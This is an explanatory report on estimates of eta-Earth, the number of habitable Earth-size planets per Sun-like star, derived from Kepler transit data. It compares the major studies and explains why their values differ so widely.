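# Eta-Earth: estimates of how many Sun-like stars have habitable Earth-size planets

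## What does eta-Earth measure, and how is it worked out from transits?

Eta-Earth, written η⊕, is the average number of rocky planets per Sun-like star that orbit where liquid water could exist on the surface. Almost every estimate relies on data from NASA's Kepler space telescope, which watched one patch of sky from 2009 to 2013 for transits, the slight dimmings of a star when a planet crosses in front of it. Published values range from about one planet per hundred stars to nearly one per star. Engineers use eta-Earth to judge how many stars a future telescope must examine to find planets worth checking for signs of life. It is also closely related to a term in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy.

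Any estimate of η⊕ depends on which stars count as Sun-like, which planets count as rocky and which orbits count as habitable. Studies use different definitions, so their published values of η⊕ often describe different quantities.

Sun-like stars are main-sequence stars (those fusing hydrogen in their cores) of spectral type F, G or K. The Sun is a G star; F stars are hotter and K stars cooler. Each study sets its own temperature limits. *The Occurrence of Rocky Habitable Zone Planets Around Solar-Like Stars*, by Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2020), covers stars between 4,800 and 6,300 K (the Sun is at about 5,780 K). A planet warm enough for liquid water orbits a cooler star so closely that tides have probably locked its rotation, which could change its climate considerably. Around a hotter star, such a planet takes so long to orbit that Kepler was unlikely to detect it.

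Kepler's data give a planet's radius but not its composition, so studies have to define "rocky" as a range of sizes. A planet that is too small loses its atmosphere, while one that is too large tends to be a sub-Neptune, with a thick envelope of gas or other volatile material. *Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that studies put the lower limit between 0.5 and 1 Earth radii (R⊕) and the upper limit between 1.5 and 2 R⊕. There is decent evidence for the upper limit, because planets of 1.5 to 2 R⊕ are noticeably scarce, as one would expect at a boundary between two kinds of planet. The evidence for the lower limit is weaker. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has yet observed an atmosphere on a planet smaller than Earth outside the Solar System.

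### The habitable zone

The habitable zone is the range of orbits where a planet with a suitable atmosphere could have liquid surface water. It depends on the instellation flux, the starlight a planet receives per unit area, which astronomers usually give relative to Earth's. Flux falls with the square of distance, so a planet that receives a flux S from the Sun orbits at 1/√S astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

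The habitable zone limits in common use come from a climate model that treats the atmosphere as a single column without clouds. *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars* (Kopparapu, Ramirez and colleagues, 2013) updated that model. When an Earth-like planet is moved closer to its star in the model, more water evaporates, and because water vapour is a greenhouse gas, the planet warms further. At a surface temperature of about 340 K, the upper atmosphere becomes wet, sunlight splits the water there, and the hydrogen escapes to space. At slightly higher stellar flux, the oceans evaporate entirely, which is called a runaway greenhouse.

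If the planet moves outward instead, carbon dioxide builds up because volcanoes keep releasing it while the weathering that removes it slows down. The extra greenhouse effect keeps the surface above freezing until the maximum greenhouse limit, at about 8 bars of carbon dioxide. Beyond that, the gas reflects away more sunlight than its added warming can make up for.

These calculations give the "conservative" habitable zone. The wider "optimistic" zone is based on the histories of Venus and Mars. Radar images suggest that Venus has had no liquid water for at least a billion years. The Sun then shone at 92% of its present brightness, and Venus receives 1.92 times Earth's flux today, so Venus was dry at 0.92 × 1.92 = 1.76 times Earth's present flux. Mars seems to have had flowing water 3.8 billion years ago, when it received 0.75 × 0.43 = 0.32 times Earth's present flux.

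Kopparapu, Ramirez and colleagues (2014) revised the limits in a paper also titled *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars*, which gives these values for the Sun. The distances and periods follow from the fluxes.

| Limit | Flux (Earth = 1) | Distance (AU) | Orbital period (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Venus (optimistic inner edge) | 1.776 | 0.75 | 240 |
| Runaway greenhouse (conservative inner edge) | 1.107 | 0.95 | 340 |
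| Maximum greenhouse (conservative outer edge) | 0.356 | 1.68 | 790 |
| Early Mars (optimistic outer edge) | 0.32 | 1.77 | 860 |

The conservative inner edge is the least certain of the four. The 2013 paper put it at 0.99 AU, just inside Earth's orbit. When the same group corrected an error in their absorption data, the column model put Earth right on the runaway limit, meaning its oceans should be boiling away. They attributed this to a flaw in the model, which cannot properly handle clouds or dry regions of the atmosphere, and moved the edge to match another group's three-dimensional simulation.

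A planet inside the habitable zone is not necessarily habitable. Mars, for example, orbits at 1.52 AU, within even the conservative limits. Whether a planet has surface water also depends on how much water it started with, and perhaps on its magnetic field and plate tectonics, none of which Kepler could measure.

### Planets per star, or stars with planets

Mars also shows why the average number of planets per star differs from the fraction of stars with at least one. Its radius is 0.53 R⊕, so under the limits that Bryson and colleagues chose in 2020 (0.5 to 1.5 R⊕), the Sun has two planets that count. If every star were like the Sun, η⊕ would be 2, while the fraction of stars with at least one such planet would be 1, its maximum.

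The average number of planets per star and the fraction of stars with at least one are nearly equal when planets are rare. If planets were distributed among stars at random, with an average of η per star, a fraction 1 − e^(−η) of stars would have at least one. That fraction is 9.5% for an average of 0.1, but only 45% for an average of 0.6.

In 2008 an expert task force advising NASA and the US National Science Foundation defined η⊕ as the fraction of stars with at least one such planet. Modern studies typically compute the average number of such planets per star, as Fernandes and colleagues note, and this report uses that meaning unless it gives a fraction of stars. An important exception is *Prevalence of Earth-size planets orbiting Sun-like stars* (2013), in which Petigura, Howard and Marcy reported fractions. Their software looked only for the strongest signal from each star. They estimated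 that including second and third planets would have raised their counts by 21 to 28% for planets of 1 to 4 R⊕ with periods of 50 to 400 days.

### What Kepler recorded

The Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars about every half hour from May 2009 to August 2013. A transiting planet blocks a share of the starlight equal to (planet radius ÷ star radius)². Earth transiting the Sun would block roughly 100 parts per million of its light for about 12 hours once a year.

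A single dip that faint could have many causes, so the Kepler team required three transits to count a detection. The observations spanned 1,420 days. A planet can transit three times in that span only if its period is 710 days or less, and at 710 days the first transit must fall at the very start and the third at the very end. Below 473 days, at least three transits always fall within the span, though gaps in the data may hide one. Kepler therefore could not detect planets in the outer part of a habitable zone like the Sun's, where periods reach 860 days. Even at shorter periods, small planets were harder to find because the stars and electronics were noisier than the designers had expected and a mechanical failure ended the survey early.

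Software searched each star's record for repeating dips. In the final data release, DR25, it found 34,032 signals. An automatic vetting program, the Robovetter, tested every signal and passed 4,034 as planet candidates. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) catalogues these candidates.

### From a catalogue to a rate

An occurrence rate is the number of planet candidates divided by the number of stars searched, corrected for planets that don't transit, transiting planets that the search missed, and candidates that aren't real planets. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) describes these corrections.

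The easiest correction is for geometry. Planetary orbits are tilted at random to our line of sight, and we see a transit only if the orbit is almost edge-on. The probability of a transit is the star's radius divided by the planet's orbital distance. For Earth and the Sun that is about 1 in 215, or 0.5%, so each transiting planet on such an orbit represents about 215 planets, nearly all of which don't transit from our viewpoint.

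Completeness is the share of real transiting planets of a given size and orbit that a search finds. Researchers measure it by adding artificial transits to the real data, running the search again and counting how many it recovers. They can't calculate it from theory alone because the noise is irregular and the software has many stages. Petigura and colleagues injected 40,000 artificial transits. The Kepler team added them to the pixel data for all their observed stars, and measured separately how many planets the search misses and how many it detects but the Robovetter rejects. Measured completeness differs significantly between versions of Kepler's software, according to *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020), so a study needs the figures for the version that produced its catalogue.

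Even then, the injections treat most targets as single stars. In *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity*, Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues (2026) took sharp images of 198 Kepler stars and found that 20% had a companion too close for Kepler to separate. The companion's light makes the transit shallower, by half if it is as bright as the main star, so a planet is harder to find than the injections suggest. Allowing for this raised their η⊕ by a factor of 1.18 to 1.46, depending on the statistical treatment, though with wide error bars.

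The last correction is for reliability, the share of candidates that are real planets. Two stars that eclipse each other can produce a signal like a planet's, and astronomers estimate the odds of this for each candidate. For small planets on year-long orbits, the bigger problem is false alarms, noise that happens to look like three evenly spaced transits.

To count false alarms, the Kepler team altered the data so that no real planet could show up in it:

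- They inverted the brightness records. Real transits become brightenings, which the search ignores, while the wave-like disturbances from Kepler's electronics look much the same upside down and still trigger detections.
- They scrambled the order of the 90-day blocks of observation. A real planet's dips no longer recur at regular intervals, while unrelated dips line up by chance about as often as before.

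Any candidate found in these data is a false alarm. Astronomers use the share of these false alarms that gets past the Robovetter to estimate how many are in the real catalogue. Thompson and colleagues found the catalogue more than 98% reliable for periods under 100 days. For weak signals at 200 to 500 days around F, G and K stars, reliability was 50.5%, so a candidate there is about as likely to be noise as a planet. The Robovetter also rejected nearly a quarter of the simulated planets in that range, and stricter tests would reject more planets along with more noise.

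This is also why researchers use a catalogue of uncertain candidates rather than the list of confirmed planets. Astronomers confirmed those planets one by one, using various methods, so there is no practical way to measure how many similar planets they missed.

Put together, the rate for some range of sizes and orbits is

$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\rho_i}{(R_i/a_i)\,C_i}$$

where N is the number of stars searched and the sum runs over the candidates in that range. R/a is the transit probability, C the completeness and ρ the reliability. Petigura and colleagues used this formula without ρ, which nobody could measure well at the time.

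Their rounded figures show how large the corrections are. They searched 42,557 stars. For planets of 1 to 2 R⊕ with periods of 200 to 400 days, the transit probability was 0.5% and completeness was about 10%. The search found no Earth-size planet in that range, but if it had found one, that planet would represent 1/0.005 = 200 planets after the correction for tilt, and 200/0.10 = 2,000 after the correction for completeness. Dividing 2,000 by 42,557 stars gives a rate of 4.7%.

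Multiplying 42,557 stars by 0.005 and 0.10 gives about 21, so for this kind of planet, the whole search was equivalent to a perfect search of about 21 stars. One detection more or less would change the estimate by almost five percentage points. If the single candidate had only an even chance of being real, the estimate would drop from 4.7% to 2.4%.

### Fitting a population model

Counting doesn't give a useful estimate when no planets are detected. The formula returns zero, but finding no planets around the equivalent of 21 stars is weak evidence that such planets don't exist.

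The alternative is to write down a formula for how common planets are at each size and orbit, and adjust it until it reproduces the catalogue. The link between the two is

observed density = true density × detection probability

where the detection probability combines the chance of a transit with completeness. In their 2020 study Bryson and colleagues made the true density a product of powers of planet radius, flux and stellar temperature. They looked for the exponents, and the overall number of planets, that best explained the DR25 candidates. To allow for reliability, one of their two methods repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping candidates at random according to how likely they were to be false. They then added up the fitted density over radii of 0.5 to 1.5 R⊕ and over the habitable zone at each stellar temperature, and averaged over the temperatures. The result is η⊕.

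A simple example shows what the model adds. Suppose a survey is equivalent to observing 400 stars perfectly for planets on short orbits and 20 for planets on long ones, and it finds 40 planets on short orbits and none on long ones. Counting gives rates of 10% and zero. If we assume that planets are equally common in both ranges, the best fit is 40/420, or 9.5%, for each. That predicts about two detections on long orbits, with about a 15% chance of finding none, so the data don't rule out the assumption. But the 9.5% for long orbits comes almost entirely from that assumption.

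Real fits rely on the same kind of assumption. Bryson and colleagues fitted their model to planets up to 2.5 R⊕ because DR25 has 56 candidates of that size or smaller near the habitable zone, but only 9 at 1.5 R⊕ or below. The larger planets, many of them probably not rocky, therefore mostly determine the fit. Any estimate of η⊕ from Kepler's data must extrapolate, which means extending a pattern from well-observed planets to sizes or orbits with few or no detections.

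## What values have the main Kepler studies found?

Four studies cover most of the range of published estimates. Petigura and colleagues assumed that small planets are equally common at short and long periods, and estimated that 22% of Sun-like stars have an Earth-size planet in the habitable zone. *Exoplanet population inference and the abundance of Earth analogs* (Foreman-Mackey, Hogg and Morton, 2014) dropped that assumption and found a rate one-third as high from the same catalogue. Bryson and colleagues estimated 0.37 to 0.60 planets per star, and Bergsten and colleagues estimated 0.10 to 0.19.

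The table gives these results and two related ones. Petigura's values are fractions of stars with at least one planet, and the rest are average numbers of planets per star. The errors cover roughly the central 68% of the probability.

| Study | Year | Stars | Radius (R⊕) | Orbits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petigura and colleagues | 2013 | G and K, 4,100–6,100 K | 1–2 | 0.25–4 times Earth's flux | 0.22 ± 0.08 |
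| Petigura and colleagues | 2013 | Same | 1–2 | 200–400 days | 0.057 (+0.017/−0.022) |
| Foreman-Mackey and colleagues | 2014 | Same | 1–2 | 200–400 days | 0.019 (+0.010/−0.008) |
| SAG13, as used in telescope design | 2017 | Sun-like | About 0.8–1.4 | Habitable zone | 0.24 (+0.46/−0.16) |
| Bryson and colleagues | 2020 | 4,800–6,300 K | 0.5–1.5 | Conservative zone | 0.37 (+0.48/−0.21) to 0.60 (+0.90/−0.36) |
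| Bryson and colleagues | 2020 | Same | 0.5–1.5 | Optimistic zone | 0.58 (+0.73/−0.33) to 0.88 (+1.28/−0.51) |
| Bergsten and colleagues, earlier model | 2022 | F, G and K | 0.7–1.5 | Conservative zone | 0.094 (+0.034/−0.025) |
| Bergsten and colleagues | 2026 | F, G and K | 0.7–1.5 | Conservative zone | 0.099 (+0.028/−0.039) to 0.123 (+0.035/−0.048) |
| Bergsten and colleagues | 2026 | Same | 0.7–1.5 | Optimistic zone | 0.157 (+0.042/−0.059) to 0.194 (+0.053/−0.072) |

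SAG13 was a NASA study group that tried to agree on a single value for planning telescopes. Fernandes and colleagues say the group settled on a value close to 0.6 in its 2017 report. But the design studies for LUVOIR and HabEx, two proposed space telescopes, assumed 0.24, also based on SAG13's work.

*Terrestrial Planet Occurrence Rates for the Kepler GK Dwarf Sample* (2015), by Burke and colleagues, gives a value of 0.77 planets per star. Fernandes and colleagues list it among estimates of η⊕ but note that Burke's group defined a habitable planet differently from the 2008 task force. The value is therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

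Hsu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Occurrence Rates of Planets orbiting FGK Stars*, measured rates only for orbital periods up to 500 days, which leaves out much of a Sun-like star's habitable zone. They also warned that the true rate in part of that range could be about half their estimate because of false alarms.

### Assuming that planets are equally common at all periods

Petigura, Howard and Marcy's software flagged 16,227 signals. They removed noise with automatic tests and by eye, then removed likely pairs of eclipsing stars, which left 603 planets. They took spectra of all 62 stars with a planet on an orbit longer than 100 days, using the Keck Observatory in Hawaii. The spectra reduced the error in the stars' radii, and so in the planets' radii, from about 35% to 10%.

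Ten of the 603 planets have radii of 1 to 2 R⊕ and receive 0.25 to 4 times Earth's flux, the range that Petigura and colleagues adopted as the habitable zone. Only two of the ten receive less light than Earth, too few to measure a rate, so they calculated one only for planets of this size with 1 to 4 times Earth's flux. After correcting for missed planets, they found that 11 ± 4% of stars have such a planet.

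They got from 11% to 22% by extrapolation. They had found that, from 1 to 100 times Earth's flux, ranges that span the same ratio of flux contain about the same number of planets. For example, about as many planets receive 2 to 4 times Earth's flux as receive 1 to 2 times. If this pattern continues to lower fluxes, the range from 0.25 to 1 contains as many planets as the range from 1 to 4, because both span a factor of four. That adds another 11%, and doubling the error as well gives 22 ± 8%.

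Most of the half they did measure is outside the habitable zone as later studies define it. A planet receiving four times Earth's flux from the Sun would orbit at 0.5 AU, well inside Venus's orbit. Even the optimistic habitable zone extends only to 1.776 times Earth's flux. If planets are distributed evenly in the logarithm of flux, 59% of those between 1 and 4 times Earth's flux are too hot to be in the optimistic zone (ln(4/1.776)/ln 4).

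The same assumption makes it easy to convert the result to any other zone:

$$\text{share of stars} \approx 22\% \times \frac{\ln(F_{\text{inner}}/F_{\text{outer}})}{\ln 16}$$

where the two fluxes are those at the zone's edges. Petigura and colleagues listed results for several published zones, which agree closely with this formula.

| Habitable zone | Flux (Earth = 1) | Share of stars |
|---|---|---|
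| Adopted for the main result | 4 to 0.25 | 22% |
| Climate model of 1993 | 1.11 to 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Climate model of Kopparapu and colleagues (2013) | 1.02 to 0.35 | 8.6% |
| Inner edge for dry or highly reflective planets | 6.92 to 0.25 | 26% |
| Outer edge for planets with hydrogen atmospheres | 4 to 0.01 | About 50% |

They described the last figure as highly uncertain. The 8.6% figure is the most useful for comparison with later work because it is based on limits close to those of today's conservative habitable zone.

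They also estimated that 5.7% of stars have a planet of 1 to 2 R⊕ with a period of 200 to 400 days. This is consistent with the 22% estimate, which covers a much wider range of orbits. Flux falls as the 4/3 power of the period, so the wider range's factor of 16 in flux corresponds to a factor of 8 in period, or three doublings. The range from 200 to 400 days is one doubling, and a third of 22% is about 7%, which is within the error on 5.7%.

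They calculated the 5.7% from how the share of stars with planets rises with orbital period. They found that 20.4% of stars have a planet of this size with a period under 50 days and 26.2% have one with a period under 100 days, a difference of 5.8 percentage points. They assumed that each further doubling of the period adds the same amount, estimated that amount from all the planets with periods beyond 50 days, and extrapolated to 400 days.

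They tested the extrapolation on ranges where they had detected planets. From planets of 1 to 2 R⊕ with periods of 12.5 to 50 days, they predicted an occurrence rate of 6.5% for periods of 50 to 100 days and measured 5.8 ± 1.6%. For planets of 2 to 4 R⊕ with periods of 200 to 400 days, they predicted 6.4% and measured 5.0 ± 2.1%. They concluded that the extrapolation was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of 2.

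But their own counts of Earth-size planets give some reason to doubt that the rate is constant. They measured a rate of 5.8% for orbital periods of 50 to 100 days and 3.2 ± 1.6% for 100 to 200 days, and detected no such planets at 200 to 400 days. The errors are large enough that the true rate could be either constant or falling at longer periods.

### Letting the rate change with period

Foreman-Mackey and colleagues reanalysed the same 603 planets with the same completeness measurements. They divided the range of periods and radii into a grid and let the rate differ from cell to cell, requiring only that it change smoothly. They also allowed for errors in the planets' measured radii, which earlier studies had ignored.

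They reported the result as a rate density, Γ⊕, which is the number of planets per star per natural-log interval of period and radius, evaluated at Earth's period and radius:

$$\Gamma_\oplus = \left.\frac{dN}{d\ln P\; d\ln R}\right|_{P=P_\oplus,\;R=R_\oplus}$$

A natural-log interval is a factor of e, or about 2.72. If Γ⊕ were 0.1 and the occurrence density were the same everywhere, a range spanning a factor of 2.72 in both orbital period and planet radius would contain 0.1 planets per star. The advantage of Γ⊕ is that researchers can estimate it without deciding where the habitable zone ends or how large a rocky planet can be.

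Petigura's estimate of 5.7% covers one doubling of period and one doubling of radius. Each doubling spans ln 2 = 0.693 on a natural log scale, so the area in log period and log radius is (ln 2)² = 0.48. Dividing 0.057 by 0.48 gives Γ⊕ = 0.12.

Foreman-Mackey and colleagues found Γ⊕ = 0.019 (+0.019/−0.010), about a sixth of that. Their fitted density over the whole range of 1 to 2 R⊕ and 200 to 400 days adds up to 0.019 (+0.010/−0.008) planets per star, a third of Petigura's figure. The two values of 0.019 match by coincidence. Dividing 0.019 planets per star by the range's area of 0.48 gives an average density of 0.04, about twice the density at Earth, because Earth is at the small end of the sizes and near the long end of the periods, where the fitted density is lower.

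They also tried out the two changes separately:

- When they kept a simple extrapolation but allowed the rate to rise or fall steadily with period, Γ⊕ dropped from 0.119 to 0.072 (+0.088/−0.047).
- When they used the smooth model but ignored the errors in radius, they got 0.040 (+0.031/−0.019).

So neither change explains the whole difference, and the wide error bars on these intermediate values make it hard to say exactly how much each contributes.

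There is decent evidence that the smooth model is the better method. Foreman-Mackey and colleagues created two artificial catalogues from populations with known rates and analysed each with both methods. For both catalogues, the smooth model gave a less precise but more accurate answer, while Petigura's method gave error bars that were too small. One of the artificial populations even copied the distribution that Petigura's group had inferred.

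The estimate of 0.019 could be too low because the catalogue includes at most one planet per star, or too high because the analysis treats every candidate as a real planet. It could also be wrong if the true rate changes abruptly near Earth's size or period, since a smooth model would miss the change.

Multiplying either value of Γ⊕ by the area the habitable zone covers in log period and log radius gives a rough estimate of η⊕. For the Sun, the conservative zone covers periods of about 340 to 790 days. With radii of 0.5 to 1.5 R⊕, the area is ln(790/340) × ln(1.5/0.5) = 0.93. If the density at Earth applied throughout this area, Petigura's Γ⊕ would give an η⊕ of 0.11 and Foreman-Mackey's would give 0.018.

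### Counting planets in each star's own habitable zone

Bryson and colleagues found much higher values for planets of the same size in the conservative zone, 0.37 to 0.60 per star. They used DR25 and more accurate stellar radii from Gaia, a European space telescope that measures the distances of stars.

They also counted planets by flux instead of period, which let them use a different habitable zone for each star. Earlier studies had often used one range of periods for all stars, such as SAG13's 237 to 860 days. That range covers much of the habitable zone of G stars but misses large parts of the zones of K and F stars.

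The values 0.37 and 0.60 are the central results of two separate calculations, not the ends of an error bar. The calculations make opposite assumptions about completeness at orbital periods beyond 500 days. The Kepler team measured completeness only up to 500 days, but most stars in the sample have habitable zones that extend past that period.

Completeness should generally fall as periods get longer, because there are fewer transits to detect. Bryson and colleagues therefore calculated the two extremes:

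- **Completeness stays at its 500-day level.** This overestimates how many planets the search could find, so the correction for missed planets is too small. The result is 0.37.
- **Completeness drops to zero at 500 days.** This underestimates how many planets the search could find, so the correction is too large. The result is 0.60.

The true value should lie between the two cases, and probably closer to the second for hotter stars, whose habitable zones are harder to search. For stars cooler than about 4,500 K, the choice hardly matters because their habitable zones lie almost entirely at orbital periods under 500 days.

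The sample contains one candidate with a period longer than 500 days, which could not have been detected if completeness there were really zero. The team kept it because completeness might be very low but not zero. The candidate has only a 67% chance of being real, but removing it would lower the upper result for the optimistic zone from 0.88 to 0.70.

Each of the two results also has a statistical error larger than the gap between them. For the conservative zone, the 68% interval for the lower case starts at 0.37 − 0.21 = 0.16 and that for the upper case ends at 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50, so a fair summary is 0.16 to 1.50 planets per star. The 95% intervals run from 0.07 to 3.77. For the optimistic zone, the central values are 0.58 and 0.88, and the 68% intervals run from 0.25 to 2.16.

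The central values also depend on the model's setup. Bryson and colleagues tried three formulas for how planet numbers depend on stellar temperature and two samples of stars, with and without accounting for errors in the measured properties of the planets and stars. With their main statistical method, central values for the conservative zone ranged from 0.15 to 0.79. They preferred the sample that included stars as cool as 3,900 K, because Kepler's detections around cooler stars are more reliable.

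Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest planets. For planets of 1.5 to 2.5 R⊕ in the same zone, the lower result is 0.16 (+0.07/−0.05), with a far smaller relative error than the 0.37 for planets of 0.5 to 1.5 R⊕. In the central fit for the smaller planets, size ranges that span the same ratio of radii contain almost equal numbers of planets, so nearly two-thirds of the planets included in the 0.37 are smaller than Earth.

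The range of planet sizes counted also explains much of the apparent disagreement between Bryson and colleagues' estimates and the 0.24 used in telescope design. When they repeated their calculation for planets of 0.82 to 1.4 R⊕, they got 0.18 (+0.16/−0.09) to 0.28 (+0.30/−0.14), a range that includes 0.24.

One might sum all this up as "half of Sun-like stars have a habitable planet", since 0.5 is about midway between 0.37 and 0.60. There are three problems with that:

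- The study counted planets per star, not stars with planets. If planets were distributed at random, averages of 0.37 and 0.60 would mean that 31% and 45% of stars have at least one. Planets tend to cluster in the same systems, so the true fractions would be lower for the same averages.
- "Half" leaves out the error. With the same random distribution, 0.16 to 1.50 planets per star corresponds to 15 to 78% of stars.
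- As with Mars, being in the habitable zone doesn't make a planet habitable.

### Correcting for unseen companion stars

Bergsten and colleagues started with 2,136 stars around which Kepler could have detected an Earth-size planet that receives as much starlight as Earth, if the star had no companion. They imaged 198 of these stars, chosen at random, with the 5-metre Hale telescope and found previously unseen companions around 20% of them.

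The true share must be higher, because the images would miss faint or very close companions. About 45% of similar stars near the Sun have companions, but that is probably too high for Kepler's targets, since the Kepler team had excluded many visible pairs. The study therefore used 20% and 45% as lower and upper limits.

For each limit, they assigned companions to Kepler stars at random and calculated how much harder small planets would be to detect. If a planet orbits the brighter star of a pair, the companion's light makes the planet look smaller by a factor of at most 1.41. If it orbits the fainter star, the factor can be above 7, because the transit blocks part of a star that contributes little of the total light. Nobody knows how planets are divided between the two stars, so the main results assume an even split.

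They then fitted a model to 2,062 planets of 1 to 3.5 R⊕ with periods of 2 to 100 days, and extended it to the habitable zone. The model lets the proportion of rocky planets change with period, since some small planets close to their stars may be sub-Neptunes that have lost their atmospheres.

| Assumption about companions | η⊕, conservative zone | η⊕, optimistic zone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 13.3% |
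| 20% of stars, even split | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| 45% of stars, even split | 12.3% | 19.4% |
| 45% of stars, all planets orbit the fainter star | 16.0% | 25.1% |

For the even split, the estimate increases by factors of 1.18 (+0.43/−0.66) and 1.46 (+0.53/−0.83). Adding companions can only make planets harder to detect, so the correction always raises the estimate. The intervals extend below 1 because the underlying model is so uncertain that two random draws from it can differ by more than the correction.

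But this is only half of the correction for companions. If a companion makes a planet look smaller than it is, some of the "Earth-size" planets in the catalogue are really larger. Bergsten and colleagues did not correct the radii of the detected planets, and note that doing so would probably lower the rate. The reduction could be substantial. Fernandes and colleagues describe a study in which 12 of 17 apparently rocky planets in or near the habitable zones of stars with companions turned out to be sub-Neptunes. Accounting for companions fully could therefore raise the estimate of η⊕ by less than a factor of 1.18, or even lower it.

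The errors on the 8.4% are also much narrower than Bryson's, at +2.2 and −3.2 percentage points, although Bergsten's group had no better data on the habitable zone. They fitted their model to the many planets with periods under 100 days, where Kepler worked well, but the conservative zone in their calculation begins at 363 days. Their errors measure how well the data determine the model's parameters, assuming that the same formula holds at several times the longest period in the fit.

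Different size limits account for only part of the gap between the two studies. If we limit Bryson's lower estimate to Bergsten's size range of 0.7 to 1.5 R⊕, using the exponent from Bryson's central fit, the estimate falls from 0.37 to about 0.25. That is still three times Bergsten's uncorrected 0.084.

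## Why do the estimates disagree, and can new observations settle them?

Bryson and colleagues (2025) distinguish disagreements caused by researchers' choices from those caused by the limits of Kepler's data. Choices of definition, catalogue and correction explain much of the spread among older estimates, and anyone can reverse them by repeating a calculation with different settings. Studies since 2020 have made similar choices, but their results still differ widely, mainly because of how researchers estimate the number of planets in parts of the habitable zone where Kepler detected few or none.

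### Definitions, star sizes and false alarms

Kunimoto and Matthews (2020) found that lowering the minimum planet size from 0.75 to 0.5 R⊕ can more than double η⊕. If planets are evenly distributed in the logarithm of radius and the maximum is 1.5 R⊕, the increase should be only 58% (ln 3/ln 2 = 1.58). Fernandes and colleagues explain that surveys miss a larger share of the smallest planets, so the correction for missed planets is larger for them. They expect other studies to be about as sensitive to the choice of minimum size.

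An error in a star's measured size carries over to its planets, and can move a planet into or out of the Earth-size range. Distances from the Gaia telescope cut the median uncertainty in the radii of Kepler's stars from about 27% to 4%. Bryson's group ran the same analysis with the old and new stellar data. For SAG13's range of planet sizes and orbital periods, η⊕ fell from 0.223 (+0.136/−0.087) to 0.126 (+0.095/−0.055). Although the error bars overlap, the difference isn't due to chance, because both results rely on the same Kepler observations.

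Correcting for false candidates had an even larger effect. With the new stellar data but without this correction, the estimate was 0.302 (+0.181/−0.113) instead of 0.126. If the two effects are independent, an analysis with the old stellar data and no correction would have given about 0.53 (0.302 × 0.223/0.126). That is close to the 0.6 SAG13 reported in 2017, before either improvement was available.

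There is good evidence that the reliability correction works. Bryson's group compared four catalogues it had made from the same observations, some with stricter vetting than others. The true number of planets doesn't depend on the catalogue, so a sound method should give similar estimates for all four. The highest central estimate was 4.5 times the lowest without the correction, and 1.6 times the lowest with it. Nearly all studies before DR25 lacked the correction, and its absence probably inflated their estimates.

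The choice of stars seems to matter less. One version of Bryson's 2020 model gave 0.40 planets per star for G and K stars and 0.63 when it also included F stars, but the uncertainty in each value is larger than the difference between them.

Comparing studies by Foreman-Mackey's Γ⊕ avoids the choice of limits, but converting Γ⊕ to η⊕ introduces another error. Bryson and colleagues warn that the result can be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the density of planets varies across the wide ranges that studies use.

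### Why Kepler detected so few Earth-size planets

Kepler's designers planned to detect a few tens of planets like Earth if every Sun-like star had one. So even if everything had gone to plan, an η⊕ of 0.1 would have meant only a few detections.

Over the hours that a transit lasts, the Sun varies less in brightness than most of the stars that Kepler observed, ranking among the steadiest third. Kepler's planners had assumed that most Sun-like stars are as steady as the Sun. For most of the less steady stars, the telescope needed to record more transits to reach the planned sensitivity.

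A design flaw in the telescope's electronics made things worse by adding ripples to the signal from some of the camera's detectors. Engineers found the flaw in ground tests but judged it too risky and expensive to open the hardware. The ripples changed with temperature, which varied over the telescope's 372.5-day orbit around the Sun. This produced dips that looked much like Earth's transits and recurred about once per orbit, close to the one-year period of a true Earth twin.

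Cosmic rays also caused false alarms, at periods of roughly 200 to 700 days. A cosmic ray can suddenly make the pixel it hits less sensitive, and the resulting drop in measured brightness sometimes lines up with random noise to look like a series of transits.

More observing time would have made up for the noise. NASA approved four more years, and simulations indicated that eight years in total would restore the planned sensitivity. But Kepler needed three of its four reaction wheels, which spun to keep it pointed steadily. One failed in 2012 and a second in 2013.

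The early end also put long orbits out of reach. For a period of P days between 473 and 710, the chance that the required three transits fall within the 1,420 days of observations is

$$\frac{1420}{P} - 2$$

if we ignore gaps in the data. That is 84% at 500 days, 37% at 600 days and zero at 710 days. Eight years of observations would have moved the limit to about 1,460 days, well past the outer edge of the Sun's habitable zone. As it is, for stars hotter than about 5,500 K, a group that includes the Sun, parts of even the conservative zone have essentially no coverage. Above 6,300 K, coverage of the whole zone drops sharply.

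Kepler has 9 candidates of 1.5 R⊕ or smaller near the habitable zone. Counting statistics alone would give an error of about a third (1/√9), but the error on Bryson's upper result of 0.60 is +150%/−60%. The extra uncertainty probably comes from doubtful candidates and from extending the fit to sizes and orbits without detections.

### Extending the pattern to smaller planets and longer orbits

With so few detections, researchers estimate η⊕ largely from planets that are bigger than Earth, closer to their stars, or both.

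A model fitted mainly to larger planets is accurate for Earth-size ones only if the same formula describes how common both are, and there is no strong reason to think it does.

The few small candidates therefore strongly affect the estimates. Bryson and colleagues repeated their 2020 fit without one or both of two candidates at the edge of the data, beyond which there are no detections. Removing either one cut η⊕ to about half, and removing both cut it to about a third. One or two candidates largely determine the fitted curve at small sizes, and the model then extends that curve to planets that Kepler didn't detect. Candidates in this range have low reliability, so one team's catalogue may include them while another's leaves them out. That difference alone could make two estimates differ by a factor of two or three.

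The test used no reliability correction, so it overstates the problem for studies that use one. Bryson's 2020 estimate already combined many fits with and without each doubtful candidate, which partly explains its wide error bars.

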